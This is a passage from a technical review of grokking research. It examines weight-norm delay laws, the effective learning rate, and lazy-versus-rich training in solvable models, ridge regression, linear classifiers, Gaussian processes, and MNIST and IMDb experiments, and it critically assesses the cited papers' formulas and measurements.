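Khanh, Hoa and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, start the clock when the network has fitted its training data. This is sensible for arithmetic, where the norm rises during fitting. With V = w² for the squared norm, their law is

T_grok − T_mem = Θ[ (1/γ_eff) ln(V_mem/V_post) ].

T_mem and T_grok are the steps at which training and test accuracy reach 99%. V_mem and V_post are the squared weight norms when the model fits the training data and after it generalises. Θ means the two sides agree up to constant factors. The contraction rate γ_eff is ηγ for plain gradient descent and at least ηγ for AdamW, the version of Adam with decoupled weight decay.

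The law assumes that memorising solutions have larger norms than generalising ones, and that training reaches a memorising solution before weight decay can prevent it. It treats the network's outputs as roughly linear in its weights near such solutions. It also assumes that test loss stays clearly higher until the norm falls. This last assumption matters most, because it is the link between norm and generalisation that the U-shaped curve is supposed to establish.

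The stated rate is off by a factor of two. If each step multiplies w by 1 − ηγ, it multiplies w² by about 1 − 2ηγ. With η = 0.001 and γ = 1, the squared norm should shrink by 0.002 per step under pure decay. Khanh and colleagues measured 0.0014, compared it with 0.001, and concluded that AdamW speeds up the contraction by about 40%. The measured contraction is slower than the correct rate of 0.002, as expected if the need to keep fitting the data holds it back. With the factor corrected, the law becomes ln(w_mem/w_post)/(ηγ), which is the *Omnigrok* formula with a different starting point.

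In their weight-decay sweep, a one-layer transformer learned addition modulo 97 from half the table, with ten seeds for each setting. The corrected formula gives the right size for the delays:

| γ | V_mem | V_post | Predicted delay, ln(V_mem/V_post)/(2ηγ) | Measured delay, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13,419 | 1,942 | 9,700 | 12,100 |
| 0.3 | 10,272 | 970 | 3,900 | 4,200 |
| 0.5 | 6,225 | 568 | 2,400 | 2,100 |
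| 1.0 | 2,648 | 266 | 1,100 | 1,000 |

The agreement is partly built in, because V_post comes from the same run after generalisation. When a norm shrinks steadily, any two of its values determine the time between them, so the table is mostly evidence that the norm shrinks steadily. At γ = 0.01 no run generalised, which the paper attributes to the decay being too weak. But those runs lasted 15,000 steps, in which decay alone would have reduced the norm by only 14%.

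Other sweeps fit less well. Cutting the learning rate 20-fold, from 0.002 to 0.0001, raised the mean time to generalise about 120-fold, from 840 steps to 100,350. As p rose from 53 to 127, the measured delay fell from 2,086 steps to 585, while the predicted delay fell only from 1,679 to 1,004. The paper reports a correlation of 0.91 between the two, but a correlation can be high even when one quantity changes much faster than the other. Modular multiplication with p = 97 took about 3.5 times as long as addition. Khanh and colleagues say the norms predict this, but ln(V_mem/V_post) was only about a fifth larger for multiplication.

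For a real forecast, they estimate V_post from the first 50 to 100 steps after the network has fitted its data. Over 60 seeds at one setting, the predicted delay was off by 34.6% on average, and it was too long in 57 cases. The delays varied by only about 19% from seed to seed, so someone who had already done a few runs at that setting would probably predict better by guessing their average. The two-constant formula in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* also had about half the average error.

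Two negative results show where the law applies. Plain gradient descent with η = 0.001 and γ = 1 never fitted the training data, because weight decay shrank the weights almost to zero first. On sparse parity, 15 networks generalised no later than they fitted their training data, and their norms rose afterwards. Under the law, a delay requires a fall in norm, so the sparse parity result is consistent with it.

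### Is the norm a cause?

Generalisation could also cause the weight norm to fall. A network that has found the general rule may be able to fit its data with smaller weights, so weight decay can shrink them without worsening the fit. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (Lyle, Sokar and colleagues, 2025) treats the causal direction as unclear and proposes a third quantity, the effective learning rate. For Adam this is η/w, the size of a step relative to the size of the weights. A large norm would then delay generalisation because each step changes the network less.

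The experiments used a small transformer without normalisation layers, trained on 20% of the modular addition table with different learning rates and amounts of weight decay. When the weights were periodically rescaled to their starting norm, the network generalised quickly with every seed. Without rescaling, it needed strong weight decay to do as well. Among the networks without rescaling, the learning rate had a larger effect than weight decay. In a related network with normalisation layers, a burst of training at a learning rate of 0.01 triggered generalisation, even after several hundred thousand steps without it. A rate of 0.001 was not enough.

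Lyle and colleagues conclude that the effective learning rate, not the norm alone, is responsible. The late bursts support this conclusion because they work without a fall in norm. The rescaling experiment doesn't separate the two explanations, because stopping the norm from growing also stops η/w from falling.

Khanh, Viet and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, separate them by varying the norm and the learning rate independently. They trained a two-layer network without normalisation on addition modulo 59. When they did not constrain the norm, the network generalised at a norm of about 55, whether it trained on 30% or 65% of the possible sums. They took this value as w_c. In new runs, they held the norm at a fixed multiple of w_c, starting shortly after the network had fitted its training data. The table gives the median number of steps to 90% test accuracy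 over 16 seeds.

| Norm held at | η = 0.001 | η = 0.008 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 w_c | 1,492 | 587 |
| 1.00 w_c | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 w_c | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 w_c | 27,925 | 16,893 |

The network generalised at every norm, so it does not have to cross w_c to do so. But the time to generalise rose steeply with the norm, roughly doubling with each increase of a tenth of w_c between 0.85 and 1.25 times w_c. The effective learning rate, η/w, can't explain this. Going from the lowest norm to the highest reduces η/w by about a third and makes generalisation take 19 times as long at η = 0.001, whereas raising η eightfold makes it only 1.7 to 3.2 times as fast. In this network, the norm therefore has a causal effect separate from its effect on η/w. This is probably because larger weights produce larger outputs, and the gradient of cross-entropy shrinks exponentially as the correct answer's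 logit rises above the others, though the paper does not test this.

These results change the interpretation of the delay formula, because a network progresses towards generalisation even before its norm reaches w_c. Progress is very slow at large norms and much faster at small ones, so a network whose norm is falling tends to generalise within a narrow range of norms. With weaker decay, the network spends longer at each norm and should generalise at a larger one. This matches the measurements, in which networks generalised at norms of 49, 55 and 63 for γ = 3, 1 and 0.3. The right arm of the U-shaped test loss may have a similar origin. If a network held at a large norm generalises after 28,000 steps, the reduced test loss measured after 10,000 steps will look high at that norm.

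When Khanh and colleagues rescaled the weights once and then left the norm unconstrained, the time to generalise stayed within about 15% of normal. Starting from smaller weights didn't help either, because the norm drifted back to its usual course. The transformer run in *Omnigrok* combined smaller initial weights with a constant norm. Given these results, the constant norm probably removed the delay.

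Normalisation layers weaken the effect of the norm. They rescale the network's signals, so the size of the weights before them no longer determines the size of the outputs. In an attention model with these layers, Khanh and colleagues could change the time by at most a factor of about two when they held the norm of any one group of weights fixed. Without the layers, the steep dependence returned, with an exponent about twice as large as in the two-layer network. In Lyle and colleagues' fixed-norm transformer, adding normalisation prevented generalisation entirely. They attribute this to overly large attention inputs, and the network generalised once they applied weight decay to the normalisation layers' scale parameters.

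A network can also generalise when its weight norm rises after it has fitted its data, instead of falling as the explanation predicts. Notsawo and colleagues observed this on modular addition when they trained with a penalty on absolute weights instead of weight decay, and it also happens in some of the solvable models that train without weight decay. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026), a companion to the delay-law paper, compares networks with matched norms. It identifies a fall in spectral entropy, a measure taken from the network's representations, rather than a change in norm, as the signal that immediately precedes generalisation.

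A small norm is not enough for generalisation either. Notsawo and colleagues trained a linear model to recover a list of 100 numbers, only five of them nonzero, from 30 measurements. With large starting weights and weak weight decay, the model fitted the measurements, and its error on the hidden list later dropped abruptly, as in grokking. But it settled on the wrong list, because the solution with the smallest norm spreads its values over many entries. With a penalty on absolute values, which favours lists with many zeros, the model recovered the correct list after a delay.

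## Solvable models and the shift from fixed to learned features

A network can fit its training data without changing how it represents its inputs. If the task requires better representations, and the network develops them only after fitting the data, it generalises late. Kumar, Bordelon, Gershman and Pehlevan proposed this explanation of grokking in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*. The explanation requires neither weight decay nor a falling weight norm. They developed it using a model simple enough to analyse by hand. However, other solvable models grok even though their features are fixed.

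### The neural tangent kernel

Let f(θ, x) be the network's output on an input x, and ∇f(θ, x) its gradient with respect to the weights, which records how strongly each weight affects that output. A gradient step on a training example x′ moves the weights along ∇f(θ, x′). This changes the output on another input x in proportion to

K(x, x′) = ∇f(θ, x) · ∇f(θ, x′).

K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). The larger K(x, x′) is, the more a gradient step on x′ changes the network's output on x, and if it is zero, the output on x does not change.

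On a training set, K is a matrix with one row and one column per example. Its eigenvectors are patterns of outputs across the examples. Gradient descent on squared loss learns each pattern at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue. A network with a fixed kernel also needs fewer examples to learn patterns with large eigenvalues, and it does badly when the right answers consist mainly of patterns with small eigenvalues.

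The kernel normally changes during training, because the gradients depend on the weights. In the lazy regime they stay so close to their starting values that

f(θ, x) ≈ f(θ₀, x) + ∇f(θ₀, x) · (θ − θ₀),

where θ₀ is the starting point. The output may still be a complicated function of x, but it is linear in the weights, and the random start has fixed its features. Under squared loss such a network ends up at the solution known as kernel regression with the initial NTK. In the rich regime the gradients change substantially and the features adapt to the task.

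The output scale s controls which regime a network is in. Multiplying the outputs by s multiplies the gradients by s and the kernel by s². Kumar and colleagues therefore divide the learning rate by s², so that the outputs change at their original speed. A network can then fit its data by moving its weights about 1/s as far as it would at s = 1, so at s = 100 its features hardly change. Kumar and colleagues also subtract the network's initial output, which would otherwise grow with s.

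Very wide networks are also lazy, because each unit has to move only a little. Small target values have the same effect. Large initial weights do too, since a given change in output then requires a smaller relative change in the weights.

### A polynomial task that needs new features

In the solvable model, the inputs are lists of d random numbers, each with variance 1/d, and the target depends on only one direction β:

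y(x) = ½(β · x)².

The network has one layer of N units with weight vectors v₁, …, v_N, and its readout weights are fixed at 1:

f(x) = (s/N) Σ φ(v_i · x),  φ(h) = h + ½κh².

The constant κ sets how curved the activation function is. If v̄ is the average of the weight vectors and M the average of the matrices v_i v_iᵀ, the output is

f(x) = s v̄ · x + ½sκ xᵀMx.

These two averages determine everything the network computes. The network solves the task when v̄ = 0 and sκM = ββᵀ, which means the units have aligned with β.

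In a wide network with random initial weights, the kernel is, up to a constant factor,

K(x, x′) = x · x′ + κ²(x · x′)².

Its eigenvalue is 1/d for linear functions and 2κ²/d² for nearly all quadratic ones. (The paper's main text has κ where its derivation gives κ².) With d = 100 and κ = 1, the network initially learns linear functions 50 times faster than the quadratic ones it needs. A lazy network would need about d²/(2κ²) = 5,000 examples to learn the target, while a network that can turn its units towards β needs on the order of d examples, or about 100.

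This leaves an intermediate range of data sizes in which grokking is possible. With too few examples, no network finds β. With enough examples, the initial features are sufficient to generalise, and the training and test losses fall together. Between these extremes, the network can fit its training data with the initial features but must change them to generalise. Kumar and colleagues show one run for each case. The network never generalised with 50 examples, grokked with 120, and generalised without a delay with 500.

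The test loss has an exact formula in this model:

L_test = ¼(|β|² − sκ Tr M)²/d² + |sκM − ββᵀ|²/(2d²) + s²|v̄|²/d.

The first term measures whether the weights have the right overall size, the second whether they point along β, and the third how much the network relies on linear functions. Since the target has no linear part, any reliance on them is an error. In the run that grokked, the third term rose first, as the network fitted its training data with the linear functions its kernel favours, and the test loss rose with it. Between about 1,000 and 2,000 epochs, the units began to align with β, the linear part shrank, and the test loss fell. The network used plain gradient descent without weight decay.

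Increasing s lengthened the delay continuously, and a small enough s removed it. At very large s, the final test loss was high because the network stayed close to kernel regression. Decreasing κ, which makes the initial features less suited to the task, also lengthened the delay. Surprisingly, it lowered the final test loss, because a network whose initial features are nearly useless has to learn better ones.

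To measure how well initial features suit an arbitrary task, Kumar and colleagues use the kernel-task alignment

yᵀK₀y / (‖K₀‖ |y|²),

where y is the list of right answers and K₀ the initial kernel. They then changed the alignment without touching the output scale, by using eigenvectors of K₀ as the labels for random inputs. When the labels were the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, training and test loss fell together. With the 70th eigenvector the network grokked, and with the 100th it never generalised. In another experiment, adding a small component of the final solution to the initial weights was enough to remove the early rise in test loss.

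The final test loss is the strongest evidence that learned features matter here. It falls below the lowest loss that kernel regression with the initial NTK can reach, so a lazy network could not have matched it however long it trained.

### Grokking while the norm rises

The weight norm rose in the polynomial runs and also in a more familiar task, addition modulo 23. Kumar and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 units on 90% of the addition table, or about 476 pairs, using squared loss and plain gradient descent, again without weight decay. The network grokked in both loss and accuracy, and the curves were the same for other primes between 13 and 31.

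Both results show that delayed generalisation doesn't require a falling norm, contrary to an account in which weight decay must first bring the norm down. A falling norm may still end the delay in other networks, such as the transformer in *Omnigrok*, whose norm did fall as it generalised.

Boursier and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, grokking cannot occur in regression without weight decay. The polynomial task is a counterexample, but it conflicts with their argument less than it seems to. They consider a network whose training gradient is already zero, so only weight decay can change its weights. In the polynomial runs, the training loss is low but not zero during the delay, and the remaining error drives the change in features. Without weight decay, then, the network has to start generalising before it fits its training data exactly.

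This account also offers a different explanation for why large initial weights delay generalization. In *Omnigrok*, the delay occurs because the weight norm has further to fall. For Kumar and colleagues, large initial weights make the network lazy, so changing the output scale s should have the same effect. In a two-layer network, multiplying all the initial weights by α multiplies the output by about α². On the polynomial task, the relative movement of the weights and the final test loss depended on the product α²s, so doubling the initial weights had roughly the same effect as quadrupling s.

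They applied the same test to the teacher-student task from *Omnigrok*, in which doubling the student's initial weights produces grokking. Lowering s removed the delay without changing those weights, and raising s lengthened it. Lowering s also removed the delay on MNIST. A one-layer transformer on modular addition grokked with γ = 1 and s = 0.5. Raising γ to 5 removed the delay, and then raising s to 1.4 restored it.

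Such sweeps are harder to interpret when the network also has weight decay. Suppose a linear model, whose features can't change, is trained by gradient descent with its learning rate divided by s². It fits its data equally fast at any s, but weight decay removes only ηγ/s² of each weight per step, where η is the learning rate at s = 1. If the model needs weight decay to generalise, a larger s delays generalisation without any change of regime. The polynomial runs avoid this problem because they had no weight decay, without which s makes no difference to a linear model.

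The transformer doesn't follow the two-stage picture closely either. Its loss differed from its linearised version's early in training, well before it generalised. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the shift from lazy to rich training is sufficient to delay generalisation but not necessary for the delay. Geometric measurements inside networks are also evidence against a strictly lazy first phase.

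### The error that weight decay leaves behind

Kumar and colleagues suggest that weight decay shortens the delay by pushing a network out of the lazy regime, but they don't calculate when this happens. Pracher and colleagues derive a time scale from the small error that weight decay leaves on the training examples.

Their main case is a two-layer ReLU network without biases, trained by gradient descent on squared loss. Doubling all its weights multiplies its output by four. Let r = f − y be the list of errors on the training examples, and let γ′ be the weight decay γ divided by the factor that multiplies the squared error in the loss. Then

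dr/dt = −(K + 2γ′)r − 2γ′y.

The last term is there because weight decay constantly shrinks the outputs, which pulls them away from their targets. While the kernel stays fixed, each component of the error settles where learning and shrinkage balance:

r_j = −[2γ′ / (Λ_j + 2γ′)] y_j,

where Λ_j is the kernel's eigenvalue for pattern j and y_j the part of the target with that pattern. If Λ_j is 200 times γ′, about 1% of that part stays unlearned. If Λ_j is twice γ′, half of it does. The patterns for which the initial features are least suited therefore keep the largest share of their error. Training accuracy can still be perfect, because the right answer only has to score higher than the others.

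The remaining error then changes the kernel. Take one pattern that the network needs for generalising, with target component y > 0, error r and kernel strength Λ. The paper approximates its growth by

dΛ/dt = −ar − 2γ′Λ,

where a measures how much the features for this pattern strengthen when the network corrects an error in it. Since r is negative, the first term raises Λ and the second lowers it. The error adjusts much faster than the kernel, so one can insert its balanced value:

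dΛ/dt = 2γ′ [ay / (Λ + 2γ′) − Λ].

Both growth and shrinkage are now proportional to γ′. Weaker decay leaves a smaller error, which changes the features more slowly. In training steps, the time scale is 1/(ηγ). This has the same form as in the weight-norm formula, but here the delay comes from the time the features take to grow rather than the time the norm takes to fall.

Left alone, Λ approaches

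Λ* = −γ′ + √(γ′² + ay).

If the network generalises once Λ exceeds some threshold, the outcome depends on ηγ and the strength of the decay. When ηγ is too small, Λ doesn't reach the threshold before training ends, and the network only memorises. Strong decay lowers Λ* below the threshold, so the network never generalises, and still stronger decay stops it from fitting the data. As decay approaches the strength at which Λ* falls to the threshold, Λ grows very slowly near the threshold, and the theory predicts a steep rise in the learning rate needed to generalise before training ends. Although Λ grows smoothly, test accuracy can jump if the correct answer overtakes the highest-scoring wrong answer at similar values of Λ on many unseen examples.

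The paper states three assumptions behind the equation for Λ: one pattern evolves almost independently of the others, a changes slowly, and a is positive. The network's structure does not guarantee that a is positive, and if it were negative, the error would weaken the useful features.

The theory also needs to know which pattern to follow. Modular addition supplies it through symmetry, because the task looks the same after adding a constant to one number and subtracting it from the other. The target is therefore a sum of waves in the first number multiplied by waves of the same frequency in the second:

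y_c(a, b) = (1/p) Σ_k e^(2πik(a + b − c)/p).

Each frequency k gives a pattern. In its formula, a and b are the two numbers to add, and c is a possible answer. For photographs, the formula for the remaining error still holds if the network meets the other conditions, but no symmetry determines which patterns the network must strengthen to generalise.

### Testing the spectral theory

The 84 by 90 grid contains 7,560 networks trained on addition modulo 23 for 24,000 steps, with learning rates from 0.1 to 100. All started from the same random weights and trained on the same 368 of the 529 pairs, so the map is detailed but covers only one seed and one split. Some networks memorised, some grokked, and some with strong weight decay forgot, meaning that their training accuracy passed 90% and later collapsed, in one case from 95% to 20%.

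The border between memorising and grokking has roughly the shape the theory predicts. At weak decay its slope on logarithmic axes is −1.17, compared with −0.90 for the fitted theoretical curve and −1 for exact 1/γ scaling. At strong decay the border turns upwards, as expected.

The fitted constants are harder to accept as a description of the features. They put the starting value of Λ at 0.9282 and the threshold for generalising at 0.9285, in scaled units, so the features would have to strengthen by only 0.03%. The fit also stretches the predicted times by a factor of 25. Pracher and colleagues warn that these are effective values, not measurements of the kernel. The agreement is therefore evidence for how the time depends on η and γ, but very weak evidence that feature growth is the cause.

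They measured that growth separately, in a network learning addition modulo 97. The network's kernel developed an increasingly clear wave pattern between steps 3,000 and 20,000, and training accuracy was already at its maximum for much of that time.

An experiment with 40 pairs of networks tested whether this structure matters. Both networks in a pair had the same initial weights and data, but for the first 3,000 steps one also received a penalty that pushed its kernel towards the kernel of a network already trained on the task. The networks with the early penalty reached 50% test accuracy after 13,528 steps on average, compared with 20,200 for the others. Better kernel structure early in training therefore makes networks generalise sooner. But the trained network's kernel already contained information about how the answers are related, so the experiment doesn't show that the error left by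 weight decay would have built the same structure.

In the 42 by 45 grid of transformers, which don't meet the theory's assumptions, the median time to 80% test accuracy was 0.92/(ηγ) steps. The weight-norm formula would give the same time if the norm had to fall by a factor of e^0.92, or about 2.5.

### Ridge regression

In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) prove that a model with fixed features can grok. Their proof covers the whole sequence of early fitting, a long period of poor test performance and eventual generalisation. The model is ridge regression (linear regression with weight decay). It predicts θ · φ(x), where φ maps each input x to m fixed features. It is trained on n < m examples, whose labels come from a teacher that uses the same features with weights θ*.

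As in any linear regression with fewer examples than weights, the data fix one part of the weights, θ_∥, and only weight decay changes the rest, θ_⊥, which is perpendicular to every training example. When the teacher's answers are all zero,

θ_⊥(t) = (1 − ηγ)^t θ_⊥(0)

exactly, and the general proof uses the same split. New inputs usually do have a component along θ_⊥, so its random initial values spoil the predictions until they have decayed. Xu and colleagues show that the time to fit the training data has an upper limit that doesn't depend on γ, while the time to generalise is at least of order 1/(ηγ). Both grow with the logarithm of the initial scale, the second one faster when γ is small.

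Their standard experiment uses n = 100, m = 1,000, η = 1 and γ = 0.0001, and both losses must fall below 0.01. With a standard estimate of the kernel's smallest eigenvalue, their formulas predict that the model fits the training data before about step 1,500 and generalises after about step 12,000. Tracking the decay of θ_⊥ directly puts generalisation near step 23,000.

The model learns almost nothing about the teacher during this delay. By the time it has fitted its data, θ_∥ already contains what can be learned from the examples, and the later improvement comes from the decay of random initial weights. The standard experiment is an extreme case. The teacher's weights have length 1 and each input coordinate has variance 1/1,000, so the correct outputs have a mean square of 0.001, and a model that always output zero would pass the threshold of 0.01. The theorem also covers less trivial teachers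 if the training set is large enough.

Ridge regression reproduces two results cited as evidence for other theories, the 1/(ηγ) scaling and the longer delay with larger initial weights. Ridge regression has no rich regime, so neither result can show that a network has entered one.

The delay also occurs when gradient descent uses momentum, which adds part of the previous step to each new one. Kim's *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) solves a linear model trained with momentum μ and shows that the slow part of the weights decays at a rate of about ηγ/(1 − μ) per step, so a momentum of 0.9 shortens the wait tenfold. In one test, this approximation gave a rate of 0.00200 and the exact solution gave 0.00208, which matched the measured rate to six digits. Some of the slowly decaying weights affect predictions on new inputs and others don't, but both kinds decay at the same rate, so a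 slow change in the weights on this time scale may have nothing to do with generalisation.

### Linear models without weight decay

Linear models can also generalise late without any weight decay. In the linear regression of Levi and colleagues, the difference between the model's weights and the right ones shrinks at a separate rate in each direction of the training data. Random data contain some directions in which the examples barely vary. Errors there hardly affect the training loss, so gradient descent corrects them slowly, but they count fully on new data. If λ is the number of input dimensions divided by the number of examples, the delay is about

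ln[1/(1 − √λ)] / [2η(1 − √λ)²]

steps. At η = 0.01 this is about 40 steps for λ = 0.1, 720 for λ = 0.5 and 56,000 for λ = 0.9. It becomes infinite as λ approaches 1. Beyond that point the examples leave some directions undetermined, and the model never generalises fully without weight decay.

Part of the apparent grokking in that model comes from the tolerance that defines accuracy. That objection doesn't apply to classifiers. Beck, Levi and Bar-Sinai's *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) finds long delays in a linear classifier without regularisation, unstable optimisation or rounding errors. The delays appear when the data are close to the point where a flat boundary can only just separate the classes. Gning and Dohmatob note that nearly flat directions of the loss slow training here too.

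Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*, find a delay even when a clear gap separates the classes. The best boundary in their setting passes through the origin, but their classifier has a bias term that can shift its boundary away from there. Late in training, only the examples nearest the boundary still affect the bias, and if one class has more of these than the other, they pull the bias away from zero. The weight vector keeps growing, roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps t. The boundary's distance from the origin is the bias divided by the length of the weight vector, so it eventually shrinks only as 1/ln t. Halving the distance reached at step 1,000 takes until about step 1,000,000. The training points are already classified correctly, but unseen points near the boundary stay misclassified until it has moved.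 The weight norm rises throughout, so a rising norm is not evidence of learned features either.

Gning and Dohmatob study a case between fixed and learned features. One input coordinate carries the right label at a small strength ε, and d others are noise. The model uses the informative coordinate through a product of two weights, u and v, so the coordinate has little influence while both are small and its influence then grows faster and faster. The noise coordinates fit most training labels early. With n examples, the informative coordinate takes over on a time scale of

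1 / [2ε(1 − d/n)],

which is 500 units of time for n = 400, d = 360 and ε = 0.01. The actual delay is several times longer if u and v start small. It occurs without weight decay, and weight decay makes it longer. Above a certain strength, the model never reaches the target accuracy. Larger initial values of u and v shorten the delay.

Both responses are the opposite of those in ridge regression, although the accuracy curves look very similar. Varying γ and the initial weights can therefore rule out some explanations of a delay. But in a real network, different parts of the initial weights may have opposite effects.

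### Gaussian processes

Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found delayed generalisation in Gaussian processes, which predict the output for a new input from the outputs of similar training inputs. One experiment used sparse parity on three bits, with 37 coordinates of random noise added to each input. Validation accuracy rose well after training accuracy. When Miller and colleagues removed the part of the loss that penalises complexity, the delayed rise disappeared.

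This shows that grokking doesn't require a neural network, but it is weaker evidence about fixed features because the model's measure of similarity changed during training. Training adjusted the kernel's amplitude and its lengthscale, which sets how quickly similarity falls with distance.

They also produced grokking in linear regression, in a very contrived setting. The model had two training points and three distracting features, and its initial weights were 0.9 on each distracting feature and 0.0005 on the useful one. It did not grok without weight decay. The ridge regression proof is better evidence because it starts from ordinary random weights.

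### Evidence that features have changed

Pracher and colleagues acknowledge that timing of the form 1/(ηγ) does not distinguish a model that learns features from one with fixed features. According to Xu and colleagues, nobody has yet given a complete proof that a network groks because it moves from lazy to rich training. When they tried to prove this for a two-layer network, they could not rule out that many small changes across its units would let it generalise early.

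Comparing a network's final performance with the best that its initial kernel allows is more informative. On the polynomial task, the network did better than that limit. *Why Do You Grok?* gives a similar limit for addition modulo p. A network with fixed features needs a constant fraction of the addition table to generalise, so one that generalises from much less must have changed its features. Both arguments depend on how well the network generalises from a given amount of data, not on how late it does so.

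Networks trained on photographs or text have no such theoretical limit for comparison, and researchers have usually made them grok by enlarging their initial weights and adding weak weight decay. Ridge regression also generalises late, and sooner when the decay is stronger, so this pattern alone does not show that a network learned new features during the delay. The network may only have lost the random part of its initial weights. Training a second model on the same data with the initial kernel held fixed would help distinguish these explanations. If that model reached the same test accuracy, feature learning would not be needed to explain the result.

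## Delays produced on purpose in images, text and molecules

Liu and colleagues first reported grokking on a standard benchmark in *Towards Understanding Grokking*. They trained a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and altered the usual training procedure until test accuracy rose long after training accuracy. *Omnigrok* repeated the experiment and added film reviews and molecules. Researchers still cite these results as evidence that grokking is general. For example, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of work on the internal mechanisms of networks, cites *Omnigrok* for the claim that grokking occurs beyond algorithmic tasks. But the researchers were trying to produce a delay with all three kinds of data, so it matters how far they had to depart from ordinary training to get one.

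### Handwritten digits with large starting weights

With ordinary training on MNIST, test accuracy rises early, without a delay. To produce one, Liu and colleagues made two changes they call nonstandard. They cut the training set from 50,000 images (60,000 in *Omnigrok*) to a random 1,000, or about 100 of each digit. They also multiplied the starting weights by a constant α greater than 1, because earlier studies had found that networks with large starting weights fit their data easily but generalise poorly.

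The network had three layers, with 200 ReLU units in each hidden layer. It trained with AdamW and squared error. The target for each image was a list of nine zeros and a single 1. *Omnigrok* gives a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 200 images. One pass through the 1,000 training images takes five steps, so a run of 100,000 steps makes 20,000 passes. The network fitted its training images quickly, but its test accuracy improved much later.

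Ignoring biases, multiplying every starting weight in a three-layer ReLU network by α multiplies its initial output by α³, which is 512 at α = 8, while the targets are still 0 and 1. The network therefore starts out as a large random function, which training has to cancel on the training images but not on any others. Ridge regression with large starting weights has the same problem, and there the delay ends when the random part has decayed, without the model learning any new features.

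Liu and colleagues measured training and test error for many combinations of weight norm and training-set size, holding the norm fixed in each run. At the standard norm, both errors were low. At a larger norm, training error stayed low but test error rose, matching the L-shaped training loss and U-shaped test loss. More training images lowered the test error by widening the range of norms at which the network generalises. With enough data, even a network with large starting weights should show little or no delay.

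The map also gives a critical training size for data without a known rule. Lines of equal test error on it are shaped like a thumb, and the tip of the thumb marks the smallest training set that reaches that error at any norm. This size has to be measured by training a network at every point of the map, and it depends on the target error chosen. For addition, by contrast, the effective theory predicted the threshold before any training, by counting relations. Both papers found that the time to generalise on MNIST rises steeply as the training set shrinks towards a certain size, as Power and colleagues had found for arithmetic.

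### The phase diagram and the 60% threshold

Liu and colleagues sorted MNIST runs into the same four phases as their addition runs. An image classifier has no clear division into embeddings and decoder, so they treated the last layer as the decoder and varied its learning rate and the network's weight decay. High values of both led to confusion. Lowering them led to comprehension, then grokking, then memorisation. Enough regularisation could therefore remove the delay on MNIST too.

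Networks in the addition model memorised when the decoder learned fast, as expected if the representation and decoder compete to learn first, but on MNIST they memorised when the last layer learned slowly. Weight decay acts in proportion to the learning rate, so a slow last layer also keeps its large starting weights for longer. This would explain the difference, and it suggests that the MNIST phases depend more on the decay of the starting weights than on competition between two parts of the network.

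An MNIST run needed only 60% validation accuracy to count as comprehension or grokking. The paper's general definition of the phases requires 90%, although its MNIST appendix gives the usual threshold as 95%. Some reduction was reasonable, because a network trained on so few digits can't be expected to get nearly all the others right. Sakamoto and Sato's MNIST run, which also started from enlarged weights, still had only 88% test accuracy at step 100,000, so it would count as memorisation under the 90% threshold.

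But a threshold of 60% is low for a network that can reach 88%. Accuracy crosses it while still rising, which shortens the measured delay, and a network can count as generalising while misclassifying two digits in five. With a threshold of 80%, some runs near the edge of the grokking phase would be classified as memorisation. The diagram is good evidence that the outcome depends on regularisation, but its boundaries are not comparable with those for addition.

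### How the delay depends on weight decay

With α = 9 and 1,000 images, Liu and colleagues found that the time to generalise was proportional to 1/γ for weight decay γ between about 0.1 and 1. If the best norm is close to the standard one, the weight-norm formula gives a delay of ln 9/(ηγ), or about 2,200 steps at γ = 1 and 22,000 at γ = 0.1. Very strong decay interfered with training. With very weak decay, the network generalised sooner than the formula implies, which Liu and colleagues attributed to implicit regularisation. For the transformer on modular addition, the relation held over a range of γ ten times as wide.

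The discrepancy at weak decay is large. Golechha (2024), in *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks*, repeated the experiment with α = 8 and γ = 0.01. For these settings, the formula predicts generalisation after 208,000 steps, but the network generalised within 100,000. By step 100,000, decay alone would have left the weights at nearly three times their standard size. Either the best norm for 1,000 images is well above the standard one, or something besides weight decay ends the delay.

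### Squared error and cross-entropy

Classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy, and a reviewer of *Omnigrok* suspected that the MNIST result depended on using squared error instead. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with cross-entropy. With this loss the network generalises over a broader range of weight norms, so they had to start with much larger weights, at α = 100, and they trained on only 200 images. Test accuracy rose to 30–40% early in training and stayed there for a long time. It then increased to about 75%, while training accuracy remained at 100%.

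They think this still counts as grokking because accuracy improved late, after a plateau, but they acknowledge that the curves are less clean than with squared error. Accuracy on the plateau was already above the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits, so the network had learned something useful before the delay. It then went from fair to better performance, whereas the networks of Power and colleagues went from chance to nearly perfect.

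*On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (2026) reports a replication, also with α = 100 and 200 images. It attributes the cross-entropy delay entirely to changes in the weight norm and concludes that squared error reveals more grokking on MNIST.

Lowering the weight norm can't directly raise accuracy in such a network, though. Without biases, shrinking all the weights of a ReLU network by the same factor scales all ten outputs equally, so the top-scoring digit stays the same. At α = 100, the outputs are initially about a million times larger than usual. Once the correct digit scores highest on every training image, its margin is so large that the loss and gradient are practically zero and learning stalls. Weight decay probably ends the delay by shrinking the outputs until the loss is large enough for the network to resume learning from its 200 images.

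### Film reviews

For text, Liu and colleagues used a two-layer LSTM, a type of recurrent network, to classify reviews from IMDb, a dataset of 50,000 film reviews, as positive or negative. They kept only the 1,000 most frequent words and padded each review to a length of 500. They trained the network with Adam, using a learning rate of 0.001 and cross-entropy loss.

With 1,000 reviews, α = 6 and γ = 1, the LSTM fitted its training data within about 100 steps, and test accuracy started to improve at around step 1,000. Liu and colleagues call the signal weak and note that the jump was less sharp than on arithmetic or MNIST. There was less room for a large jump because guessing already scores 50%. Test accuracy began to improve about when one would expect from weight decay, since these settings shrink the weights by a factor of e every 1,000 steps if the decay is decoupled from the gradient.

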